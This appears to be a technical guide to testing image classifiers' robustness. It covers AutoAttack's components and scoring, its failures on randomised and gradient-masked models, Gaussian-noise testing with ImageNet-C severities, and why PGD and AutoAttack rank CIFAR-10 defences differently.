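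FAB uses the gradients of the logits directly, so it still works when the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. On the network by Atzmon and colleagues, accuracy was 79.67% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 40.73% under FAB. But FAB fails completely on a model by Xiao and colleagues (2020) whose output jumps abruptly as the image changes. The model's accuracy under FAB is 79.28%, the same as its clean accuracy.

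Square Attack is a black-box attack based on random search. At each step, it picks a random square in the image, proposes a new perturbation for it, runs the model once and keeps the change if the loss improves. The squares start by covering about 80% of the image and shrink on a fixed schedule. Croce and Hein took this schedule from a version with 10,000 queries but stopped at 5,000, so the attack never reaches the schedule's smallest squares.

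Square Attack is usually the weakest of AutoAttack's four attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 models. It left 53.10% accuracy on the adversarially trained model by Mądry and colleagues, while targeted Auto-PGD left 44.28%. AutoAttack includes it for models with useless gradients, such as the one by Xiao and colleagues. On that model, Square Attack left 20.44% accuracy, while the best gradient attack left 32.34%. Square Attack was also the strongest attack on eight of nine MNIST models and tied for strongest on the ninth.

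### Standard settings and scoring

Croce and Hein (2020), in *AutoAttack*, the documentation for their code, list the standard attacks in this order:

| Attack | Runs per image |
|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | One untargeted run of 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | Nine runs of 100 steps, one per target class |
| Targeted FAB | Nine runs of 100 steps, one per target class |
| Square Attack | One run of up to 5,000 queries |

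The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. They cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only 9 of 999 on ImageNet. Croce and Hein introduced the targeted versions of DLR and FAB in August 2020, so earlier AutoAttack scores come from a somewhat different test. AutoAttack+, a version that takes more compute, adds untargeted runs with five restarts.

Two mistakes are easy to make when connecting a model. The code requires pixel values between 0 and 1, so any further rescaling has to happen inside the model, or ε will not set the perturbation limit the tester intended. The model must also return logits, not probabilities.

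An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. If Sᵢ is the set of images that the model still classifies correctly after attack i, and N is the number of test images, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{|S_1\cap S_2\cap S_3\cap S_4|}{N} \;\le\; \min_i \frac{|S_i|}{N}.$$

The combined figure is lower than that of the best single attack whenever another attack succeeds on an image that the best one missed. On one CIFAR-10 model by Wang and Zhang (2019), the four attacks run separately left 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22% of images correctly classified, in the order of the table. Together they left 29.35%, so 184 of the 10,000 images withstood FAB, the strongest single attack, but not all of the others. The average of the four figures, 47.03%, would not be useful, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works. On the model by Mądry and colleagues, the combination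 succeeded on only 24 more images than targeted Auto-PGD did alone.

Using several attacks also protects the tester if one of them fails badly. Across the 49 deterministic models that Croce and Hein tested, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was up to 89 points worse than the best attack on the same model, Square Attack up to 70 and FAB up to 59. Targeted Auto-PGD was never more than 12 points worse.

### Cost and shortcuts

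Because each attack runs only on the images that survived the earlier ones, fragile models are cheap to test and robust models expensive. Melis, Scionis and colleagues, in *Less is More?*, a 2025 conference paper, measured the cost on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255. They counted each forward or backward pass through the model as one query. The first two models in the table are adversarially trained, while the defence of the third relies on masked gradients:

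| Attacks run so far | WideResNet-28-10 | XCiT-L12 | Sparse ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 71.4% (196 queries) | 60.0% (195) | 34.4% (142) |
| Plus targeted Auto-PGD | 67.8% (1,440) | 58.1% (1,261) | 23.3% (610) |
| Plus FAB | 67.8% (3,290) | 58.0% (2,844) | 23.3% (1,210) |
| Plus Square Attack | 67.8% (6,683) | 58.0% (5,746) | 13.7% (1,766) |

The query counts are averages per image, and they imply that an image that survives every attack takes about 9,700 queries, compared with about 200 for one that the first attack succeeds on. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues compared AutoAttack with attack ensembles limited to 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries, and they also list AutoAttack's query count as varying by model. To give another method the same amount of computation as AutoAttack, a tester therefore has to measure how much AutoAttack uses on each model first.

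AutoAttack can take hours to run. Croce and colleagues needed 11.8 hours on one Tesla V100 graphics processor to test a WideResNet-28-10 with 62.82% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A small ImageNet model with 25.31% robust accuracy took 1.6 hours, partly because RobustBench uses a fixed sample of 5,000 ImageNet images instead of all 50,000. Repeating a run with a new random seed usually adds little, since the standard deviation of the score across four seeds was at most 0.018 percentage points.

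Melis and colleagues conclude that FAB and Square Attack add almost nothing on ordinary robust models. On the WideResNet, leaving out both would have cut the number of queries by 78% without changing the score. But a tester often doesn't know in advance whether a model is ordinary. Without Square Attack, the sparse ResNet-18 would have scored 23.3% instead of 13.7%, and a tester could not have detected the error from the gradient attacks' results.

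FAB is safer to drop than Square Attack. It accounted for 28% of the queries on the WideResNet and lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 points on any of the models, but it was the strongest single attack on the Wang and Zhang model above. If Square Attack takes too much compute to run on the full test set, running it on a few hundred of the surviving images should still expose a large failure of the gradient attacks.

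Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, ran a reduced AutoAttack evaluation that left out FAB, cut the number of Auto-PGD steps from 100 to 40 and used only a quarter of the CIFAR test images. The resulting scores were about 0.5 points above those on RobustBench. Wang argues that comparisons between the models remain fair because they all went through the same test.

That argument is weaker than it sounds, because the two kinds of shortcut cause different errors. Using fewer images can make the score too high or too low, while using fewer steps or attacks can only raise it, and may raise it more for one model than for another. Wang compares existing models with versions that have a new final layer, which he describes as hard for gradient attacks, so the shorter attack could easily favour the new versions. His smallest reported gain is 0.4 points on CIFAR-100, or about ten of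 2,500 images, which is less than the 0.5 points that the shortcuts added. His gain of 5.6 points for one CIFAR-10 model is much harder to explain this way.

### Models that randomise their output

The standard version of AutoAttack assumes that a model always gives the same output for the same image. If the model adds random noise or picks a random sub-network each time, the gradient changes each time it is computed, and an image that fools the model once may not fool it again. The usual remedy is to average several gradients computed at the same point, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EoT). Averaging 20 gradients reduces the random variation by a factor of about 4.5, but each step takes 20 times as much computation.

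AutoAttack's version for randomised models, called "rand", runs only two attacks, untargeted Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and with DLR, and averages 20 gradients per step. FAB is unsuitable because it stops at or very near the boundary, where a slight random change in the model can restore the correct class. In their original tests, Croce and Hein also ran a modified Square Attack on most of the models, accepting a change only if it improved the average loss over 20 passes. For all nine randomised set-ups, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the papers that introduced them, and in one case accuracy fell from 47.6% to 9.92%.

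Randomness can also get in by accident. If a model in PyTorch, a neural network library, is left in training mode during the test, dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network, stays active. Running the model twice on the same images and comparing the logits will reveal this.

### An ensemble that AutoAttack failed to break

In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) built a model on which AutoAttack fails almost completely. They placed a small image-denoising network in front of an existing classifier and trained only this front end, for at most one epoch (one pass through the training data) and with an extremely small learning rate. The front end barely changes the image, so clean accuracy stays about the same. Although it has none of the parts that usually destroy gradients, the gradients that pass through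 it are nearly useless to an attack.

A single model of this kind still fails under Square Attack, which doesn't need gradients. Boytsov and colleagues therefore combined three such models into an ensemble that picks one at random for every query. Square Attack judges each change by the model's output, and it can no longer tell whether a better output comes from its own change or from a different model. The table shows accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255, for classifiers that had first gone through adversarial training with a budget of 2/255:

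| Attacks run so far | Single model | Random ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 92.6% | 93.8% |
| Plus Auto-PGD, DLR | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Plus FAB | 92.4% | — |
| Plus Square Attack | 41.0% | 90.8% |
| Adaptive attack instead | 15.2% | 18.2% |

The last row comes from an adaptive attack, one designed for a particular defence. Because the front end hardly changes the image, Boytsov and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on the classifier without the front end, then tested the complete model on the resulting images. This reduced the ensemble's accuracy from 90.8% to 18.2%. The 99% confidence intervals are ±2.5 and ±3.6 points, so the small sample cannot explain the gap.

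AutoAttack can work well on random ensembles without masked gradients. In a second experiment, Boytsov and colleagues combined three adversarially trained networks with different designs and no front ends. For the ensemble trained with a budget of 2/255, accuracy was 64% under ordinary PGD and 29% under AutoAttack, close to the 30% its members averaged individually under PGD. AutoAttack's failure on the first ensemble required both masked gradients and randomness.

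There were at least two reasons to doubt the 90.8%. It is more than 15 points above the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench in the same norm and at the same budget. The models also failed the very-large-ε test used for PGD. Boytsov and colleagues found that the accuracy of their models with front ends fell slowly as the budget grew and did not reach zero even at ε = 1.

### Warning flags and adaptive attacks

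AutoAttack has printed automatic warnings since September 2021. One appears if the black-box Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the white-box gradient attacks have finished. Others appear if a model seems to break one of RobustBench's three entry rules, for example by randomising its output.

Croce and colleagues based the first warning on the model by Xiao and colleagues. AutoAttack reduced the model's accuracy to 18.50%, far below the 52.4% its designers reported, and Square Attack accounted for more than ten points of that drop. Running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one reduced the accuracy to 7.40%. The warning correctly indicated that the 18.50% score was too high, but not by how much.

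Boytsov and colleagues' single model would set off the same warning, because Square Attack lowered its accuracy by 51.4 points. The ensemble is harder to check. When AutoAttack detects a randomised model, it prints a message recommending the "rand" version, but Boytsov and colleagues call this message easy to miss. The "rand" version leaves out Square Attack, so it cannot make the comparison behind the 0.2-point warning. That warning can also be a false alarm, because Square Attack is often the strongest attack on MNIST, even against ordinary adversarially trained models.

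RobustBench's entry rules exclude randomised models, so the ensemble could not enter. Croce and colleagues defend the rules by arguing that no standard test works reliably on the excluded defences. For randomised models, even the meaning of robust accuracy is unclear, because the decision on an image can differ between runs. Croce and colleagues admit that the rules may discourage research on such defences and say they will relax them if reliable tests become available. Boytsov and colleagues' single model might well still qualify, because it is deterministic and runs no optimisation loop. It would then enter with a score of 41.0%, although its robust accuracy is at most 15.2%.

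The leaderboard therefore also accepts results from other attacks, including adaptive ones, and shows the lowest known accuracy in a separate column. For the top CIFAR-10 entry in 2021, an additional gradient attack lowered accuracy only from 66.58% to 66.56%. This suggests that AutoAttack is nearly as strong as the best known gradient attacks on adversarially trained models, but it is weaker evidence about attacks that work differently.

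Wang's tests of his new final layer illustrate how to design an adaptive attack. The layer compares each image with class averages. It computes these averages partly from the other images in the batch, using the labels that an ordinary classifier predicts for them. A tiny change to an image can flip one of these labels and shift the averages abruptly, so a gradient from the previous step may point the wrong way. Wang therefore attacks two smoother stand-ins, the ordinary classifier alone and a version of the model that uses probabilities in place of fixed labels. He then tests the resulting images on the real model and also runs Square Attack on it directly. Attacking the ordinary classifier was enough to defeat an early design that relied only on the batch averages and had seemed robust.

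### Are the perturbations realistic?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, object that AutoAttack's perturbations at 8/255 are too easy to notice. They trained a simple detector on the spatial frequencies of normal and attacked images, then counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier and escaped the detector. The table gives the share of attacks that did both when the detector saw only the input images:

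| Attack | CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixels) | ImageNet at 32 × 32 | ImageNet at 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.0% | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| AutoAttack | 0.0% | 11.0% | 4.3% |
| DeepFool | 53.3% | 53.0% | 48.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 42.7% | 48.3% | 46.0% |

DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack look for a small perturbation instead of using the whole budget. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that RobustBench's setting is unrealistically strong and might hold back defences that would be useful in practice. They also argue that results on CIFAR-10 may not apply to larger images, where attacks are easier to detect.

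The first objection is hardly specific to AutoAttack, since the detector caught PGD just as often. The experiment also used networks without adversarial training. A tiny change can fool such a network, so DeepFool can stop almost immediately, while PGD and AutoAttack use most of the perturbation budget. On a robust model, DeepFool would also need larger perturbations, which might be easier to detect.

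A more basic problem is that none of the attacks tried to avoid the detector. An attacker who knows about it can search for an image that fools both the detector and the classifier, and a worst-case test of the whole system would have to include that search. The detector also raises false alarms. It missed none of the AutoAttack images on CIFAR-10, but its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was 96.3%. If the test used equal numbers of normal and attacked images, the detector rejected about 8% of the normal ones.

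The point about image size is stronger, because the same ε allows a much larger total change on a larger image. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a perturbation can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74 on a 32 by 32 image and up to 6.96 on a 128 by 128 image. RobustBench applies its smaller ImageNet budget to every model regardless of input resolution. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the attack's search space is not fully comparable between ImageNet models with different resolutions and cropping, and they treat resolution as part of a model's design.

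## Running a Gaussian-noise test

A noise test needs only a random number generator and one run of the model per noisy image, with no gradients or search. But its result depends on details that are easy to get wrong, including when the tester adds the noise and the file format of the images.

### The procedure

The tester chooses a noise level σ and a number of draws K, then does the following for each test image:

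1. Scale the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1.
2. Draw an independent random number for each value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and add it.
3. Clip the results to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Apply any further rescaling the model expects, classify the image and record whether the answer is right.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new noise until there are K results.

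Noise accuracy is the share of correct answers over all images and noise draws. *ConwayNet* (2026) gives a similar protocol that also rounds each clipped value down to one of the 256 levels used in ordinary image files. This changes each value by less than 0.004, so it has little effect unless σ is tiny.

Adding the noise after the rescaling in step 4 is a more serious mistake. Many models subtract the average pixel value and divide by the standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. Noise with σ = 0.1 added after that division is only as strong as σ = 0.025 on the original scale, so the model looks much more robust than it is.

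Confusing the noise's standard deviation (σ) with its variance (σ²) also changes the test. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) describes its noise as having a variance of 0.26, but the benchmark code it relies on uses 0.26 as the standard deviation. Anyone who followed the paper's description would set σ to 0.51, almost twice the intended level.

### Noise levels and ImageNet-C

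The standard noise levels come from ImageNet-C, a benchmark of corrupted photographs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applied 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to the ImageNet validation images. Each corruption has five severity levels, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the dataset. The paper also released a CIFAR-10 version, CIFAR-10-C.

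The table gives the σ for each severity of Gaussian noise, taken from a copy of the benchmark's code in yamle, a Python library. The third column gives the root-mean-square change in pixel values after clipping, calculated from the peak signal-to-noise ratios in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026). These ratios fall from 22.3 to 10.6 decibels as severity increases. They were measured by applying the ImageNet-C noise to photographs from a different collection, COCO.

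| Severity | σ in ImageNet-C | Typical change after clipping | σ in CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.076 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.112 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.162 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.221 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.294 | 0.10 |

A severity number means little without its σ, because benchmarks scale severity differently. The strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C is weaker than the second level in ImageNet-C. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) call σ = 0.1 "mild" on CIFAR-10 and use levels up to 0.5. They chose these levels by eye, so that the images looked about as degraded as under their other corruptions.

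If σ is too small, every model scores close to its clean accuracy and the test can't distinguish them. If σ is too large, the noise may hide the object, and counting a wrong answer as an error is no longer fair. *ConwayNet* extends the scale to σ = 1.20, where about two thirds of mid-grey pixel values turn fully black or white. Testing several levels and reporting each one separately is safest, because an average can hide the level at which a model starts to fail.

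ImageNet-C results often come as a Corruption Error, which looks like an error rate but isn't one. It is the model's error summed over the five severities, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an early neural network:

$$\mathrm{CE} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_s}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_s^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

AlexNet's average error under Gaussian noise is 88.6%, according to *VITA* (2022), so a reader can convert the published values back into noise accuracy:

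| Model | Clean accuracy | Corruption Error, Gaussian noise | Implied noise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 100% | 11% |
| SqueezeNet | 58.2% | 107% | 5% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 87% | 23% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 80% | 29% |

Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative version, which subtracts the clean error from each term. On that measure ResNet-50 does slightly worse than AlexNet, because noise raises its error by 47 points and AlexNet's by 45. These models had trained only on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the benchmark's own corruptions and ask researchers who do so to disclose it.

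### What clipping changes

At severity 5, clipping reduces the typical change from 0.38 to about 0.29. *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (2023) gives a mean ℓ2 length of 99.3 for this noise in ImageNet-C, which implies an even larger reduction, since unclipped noise on a 224 by 224 image would have a length of about 147.

Clipping also makes dark areas brighter and light areas darker on average. A black pixel value can't get darker, so half the noise draws leave it unchanged and the other half brighten it. On average it rises by 0.4σ, or 0.15 at severity 5. White values fall by the same amount, so strong clipped noise lowers the contrast of the image.

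Clipping is still the right default because an image file can't store values outside the range, and PGD and AutoAttack also stay within it. The main reason to skip it is to compare a model with the distance formulas below, which apply to unclipped noise.

### The compressed-file pitfall

The public ImageNet-C images are lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also contains compression artefacts. These are hard to see but can greatly change the score. Ford and colleagues tested an Inception v3 network trained on Gaussian noise. At severity 5, it scored 57% when they added the noise in memory and 10% on the released files.

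An ordinary Inception v3 lost far less. The table shows accuracy on Gaussian noise, averaged over the five severities:

| Training | Noise added in memory | Released JPEG files |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 40.3% | 36.6% |
| Images with Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.4 | 67.5% | 40.3% |

The benefit of noise training is 27.2 points in the first column and 3.7 in the second. Ford and colleagues attribute the drop to the compression. The network had probably adapted to noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, and compression destroys that independence.

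The maintainers of ImageNet-C strongly prefer the released files, arguing in their instructions (copied on ecosyste.ms) that fixed files make the evaluation deterministic and consistent. This is a good reason to use them when comparing a model with published ImageNet-C scores. But the files are compressed, so the score measures robustness to noise plus compression. A tester can get the same consistency for noise alone by fixing the random seed or saving the noisy images without loss. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) avoids confusing the two by listing noise with and without compression as separate tests.

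CIFAR-10-C doesn't have this problem because its files are uncompressed arrays. Each file holds all five severities in order, with 10,000 images per severity (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P*). A test at severity 5 should therefore use only the last 10,000 images of the Gaussian-noise file.

### How many draws to make

The number of draws depends on whether the tester wants one average for the whole test set or an error rate for each image. For the average, a few draws are enough. With M images and K draws per image, the standard error is

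$$\sqrt{\frac{V}{M} + \frac{W}{MK}},$$

where V is the variance of noise accuracy between images and W is the average variance between draws of the same image. In the earlier example of a model with 80% noise accuracy on 10,000 images, one draw per image gave a standard error of 0.40 percentage points. If V = 0.10 and W = 0.06, ten draws reduce it to 0.33, and even an unlimited number would leave 0.32.

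Testing two models on exactly the same noisy images makes the comparison more precise. If their noise accuracies are 80% and 81%, separate tests on 10,000 images each give the difference a standard error of 0.56 percentage points. If both models are tested on the same 10,000 noisy images, and one model is right and the other wrong on 6% of them, the standard error falls to about 0.24 points.

Measuring how much the score varies between training runs requires retraining the model, not just repeating the noise. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues therefore repeated each experiment ten times, including the training, and reported the mean and standard deviation. Such repeats are necessary for a claim about a training method, but not for one about a single finished model.

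Measuring the error rate μ of a single image takes far more draws. The chance of seeing no errors in K draws is (1 − μ)^K, which leads to these numbers:

| Aim | Draws needed if μ = 1% | Draws needed if μ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of at least one error | 69 | 693 |
| 95% chance of at least one error | 299 | 2,995 |
| 99% chance of at least one error | 459 | 4,603 |
| Standard error equal to a tenth of μ | 9,900 | 99,900 |

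A rule of thumb follows from the second row. If K draws produce no errors, the tester can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/K. For example, 100 correct answers in a row rule out an error rate above about 3% at that confidence level, but they don't rule out a rate of 1%.

### Average accuracy or correct on every draw

Some testers count an image as robust only if the model classifies every noisy copy of it correctly. This score depends on K, the number of noisy copies drawn per image, and can rank models differently from average accuracy. Suppose model C is always right on 90% of images and always wrong on the rest, while model D is wrong on 1% of the noisy copies of every image. Model D has the higher average accuracy, 99% against 90%. With ten copies per image, both models get every copy right on about 90% of images. With 100 copies, the share is still 90% for model C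 but only 37% for model D, and with 1,000 copies it is almost zero for model D.

Real models somewhat resemble model D. Ford and colleagues trained and tested a CIFAR-10 model with noise at σ = 0.1 and found that about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least 0.1%. Over 1,000 draws, each of those images has at least a 63% chance of being misclassified at least once, so no more than about 75% of the test set would be classified correctly on every draw.

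The every-draw score is the accuracy under a weak attack that searches at random, and like the accuracy under any attack, it overstates worst-case accuracy. Average accuracy is the better score for a noise test because its expected value doesn't change with K. A paper that reports the every-draw score should at least state K.

Neither score directly gives the share of correctly classified images that the noise turns into errors. Subtracting noise accuracy from clean accuracy understates that share, because noise also turns some wrong answers into right ones. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) found that estimates based on the drop in accuracy were too low by 3.1 percentage points on average, across 36 ImageNet models and 19 kinds of perturbation that did not use gradients. Recording the result for each image avoids the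 problem.

### From an error rate to the nearest error

For a linear classifier with two classes, the error rate in Gaussian noise exactly determines the distance to the nearest error. Suppose the classifier labels a perturbed copy x of an image x₀ correctly as long as w·x + b is positive. The distance from x₀ to the boundary is d = (w·x₀ + b)/‖w‖.

Noise η can push the image over the boundary only through its component in the direction of w, which is w·η/‖w‖. This component is a weighted sum of independent normal numbers, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. It is therefore normal with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The classifier makes an error when the component is below −d, so the error rate is

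$$\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Ford and colleagues give the example of a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is at an ℓ2 distance of 0.23 from the clean image. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away, about 24 times as far. In three dimensions, a typical noisy point would be 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error.

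The same calculation for other error rates at σ = 0.1 shows how slowly the distance grows:

| Error rate in noise | Distance to nearest error | Typical noise length as a multiple of that distance, CIFAR-10 | The same, ImageNet (224 × 224) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 43 | 303 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 24 | 167 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 18 | 126 |
| 0.0001% | 0.48 | 12 | 82 |

Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance to the nearest error. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with very strong noise (σ = 0.6), the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for that distance to exceed 5. No noise test could confirm such a rate, since doing so would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ draws without an error.

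The formula depends on a flat boundary. In the earlier two-pixel example, it is exact for model B, whose 2.3% error rate at σ = 0.1 gives the correct distance of 0.2. For model A, whose errors fill a small disc, an error rate of 0.44% gives a distance of 0.26, but the nearest error is only 0.04 away. With more than two classes, even a linear classifier has several boundaries that add to the error rate, so the nearest error can be somewhat farther away than the formula predicts.

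### What the isoperimetric inequality bounds

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is a related theorem that needs no assumption about the shape of the boundary. Take all the error sets that random noise hits with the same probability μ. The theorem states that a flat half-space keeps noisy images farthest from an error, and every other shape brings them at least as close. If μ is below 50%, at least half of the noisy copies of an image therefore lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. More generally, the share of noisy copies within distance ε of an error is at least

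$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \varepsilon/\sigma\big).$$

With a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99.6% are within 0.5. If an attacker starts from the noisy copies and has an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the model's worst-case accuracy on them is at most 0.4%, although its noise accuracy is 99%. (The theorem ignores the limits of the pixel range, so the nearest error may not be a valid image.)

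The bound limits the distance to the nearest error from typical noisy images, but not from the clean image. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier could be right about everything within a distance of 5.71 from the clean image and wrong about everything beyond it. At σ = 0.1, it would misclassify about 1% of noisy copies. A typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the clean image, so it would be only about 0.17 from an error, while the clean image would be 5.71 from one. For the clean image, 0.23 is therefore a prediction that holds only if the boundary is roughly flat.

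### How closely networks follow the prediction

Ford and colleagues tested that prediction on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 1 to find the nearest error they could. Most results lay close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted.

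This is good evidence about the typical image but weaker evidence about any particular one, because each plotted point is the median of 50 images and hides much of the variation among them. PGD also gives only an upper bound on each distance.

To predict the distance to the nearest error of any kind, a tester needs the total error rate, not the rate for one wrong class. In one of the paper's examples, an ImageNet model classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle at σ = 0.08. The formula puts the nearest poodle error at a distance of about 0.25, and a targeted attack found one at 0.19. But an untargeted attack found an error of a different class, indri, at only 0.024.

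Ford and colleagues also compared five models with the isoperimetric bound. They drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and ran 200 steps of PGD from each copy. The median distance from a noisy copy to an error was already close to the largest value the bound allows for the observed error rate. That distance could not have been much larger unless the models also made fewer errors in noise.

A tester can use the linear formula as a rough check on an attack. If a model misclassifies 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1 but PGD finds no errors within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 for most images, the attack may be failing. This result is a good reason to run the checks for gradient masking, but it doesn't prove a failure, because adversarially trained models can deviate from the formula in the same direction.

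## When PGD and AutoAttack rank models differently

A model usually scores higher under PGD than under AutoAttack, but this alone doesn't change how two models rank. If PGD overestimated every model by exactly 3 points, the ranking would stay the same. The order reverses only if PGD overestimates the weaker model more than the stronger one, and the difference is larger than the gap between their AutoAttack scores.

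Suppose model A has the higher accuracy under AutoAttack. Write r for a model's AutoAttack accuracy and e for the number of points by which its PGD accuracy exceeds r. PGD then puts model B ahead exactly when

$$e_B - e_A > r_A - r_B .$$

The CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack and 44.83% under PGD with a step size of ε/4, a difference (e) of 0.79 points. The feature-scattering model by Zhang and Wang has 36.64% and 66.79%, so its e is 30.15 points. The model by Mądry and colleagues leads by 7.40 points under AutoAttack, but Zhang and Wang's model leads by about 22 points under PGD because its e is 29.36 points larger.

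Comparing PGD and AutoAttack rankings assumes that only the attack has changed. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) ranks models only if they share the task, norm, budget, attack settings, test images and scoring rule, but its own two reference scores count different images. Its 50-step PGD scores include only images that every model classifies correctly without an attack, while its AutoAttack scores come from RobustBench, which counts every image in its test sample. If two models swapped ranks between the two scores, the choice of images could be the reason.

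### Twenty-five CIFAR-10 defences in 2020

Croce and Hein ran each of AutoAttack's four attacks separately on 25 published CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy is the closest of the four to an ordinary PGD test. The four models that rank highest under this attack finish 25th, 17th, 22nd and 16th under the full ensemble. The table shows them with three other models for comparison:

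| Model | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Rank by cross-entropy | Rank by all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang (2020), clean accuracy 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 1 | 25 |
| Zhang and Xu (2020) | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% | 2 | 17 |
| Wang and Zhang (2019), clean accuracy 92.82% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% | 3 | 22 |
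| Zhang and Wang (2019), feature scattering | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% | 4 | 16 |
| Carmon (2019) | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% | 5 | 1 |
| Mądry (2018) | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 19 | 10 |
| Chan (2020) | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 25 | 24 |

Spearman's rank correlation ρ measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, it is

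$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For all 25 models, the squared differences between the cross-entropy ranking and the full ranking add up to 2,170, so ρ is only 0.17. The two rankings disagree about 116 of the 300 possible pairs of models.

Seven models cause most of this disagreement. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy overestimates their robust accuracy by more than 13 points each relative to the full ensemble, and that of the other 18 by less than 9. Of the 116 reversed pairs, 109 include at least one of the seven. Excluding them raises ρ to 0.96, but this is partly circular because removing the models with the largest gaps is bound to improve the agreement.

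The targeted DLR attack and FAB exposed the four top-ranked models. Each reduced the model by Pang to zero. Targeted DLR was the strongest single attack on the models by Zhang and Xu and by Zhang and Wang, while FAB was slightly stronger on the model by Wang and Zhang. Changing the loss accounts for most of the drop. On the model by Zhang and Xu, Auto-PGD left 71.40% with cross-entropy, 49.40% with untargeted DLR and 37.54% with targeted DLR. (The untargeted DLR attack had five restarts and the cross-entropy attack only one run, so the first step isn't due to the loss alone.)

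A tester with only the cross-entropy and Square Attack scores would have had a warning. The black-box Square Attack left a lower accuracy than cross-entropy on all four models and on one other of the seven with large gaps, but on none of the remaining 18. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* also found a very large gap between accuracy under single-step FGSM and under AutoAttack for both feature scattering and Zhang and Xu's Adversarial Interpolation.

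Ranking the models by each attack alone gives these correlations with the full ensemble:

| Attack used alone | Rank correlation with all four | Top-ranked model |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 0.17 | Pang (25th under all four) |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 0.998 | Carmon (1st) |
| FAB | 0.80 | Carmon (1st) |
| Square Attack | 0.24 | Chan (24th) |

In the table, Auto-PGD with a suitable loss and several targets almost reproduces the full ranking. Part of this agreement is automatic, because each attack also contributes to the combined score, but the result still shows that PGD as such isn't the problem.

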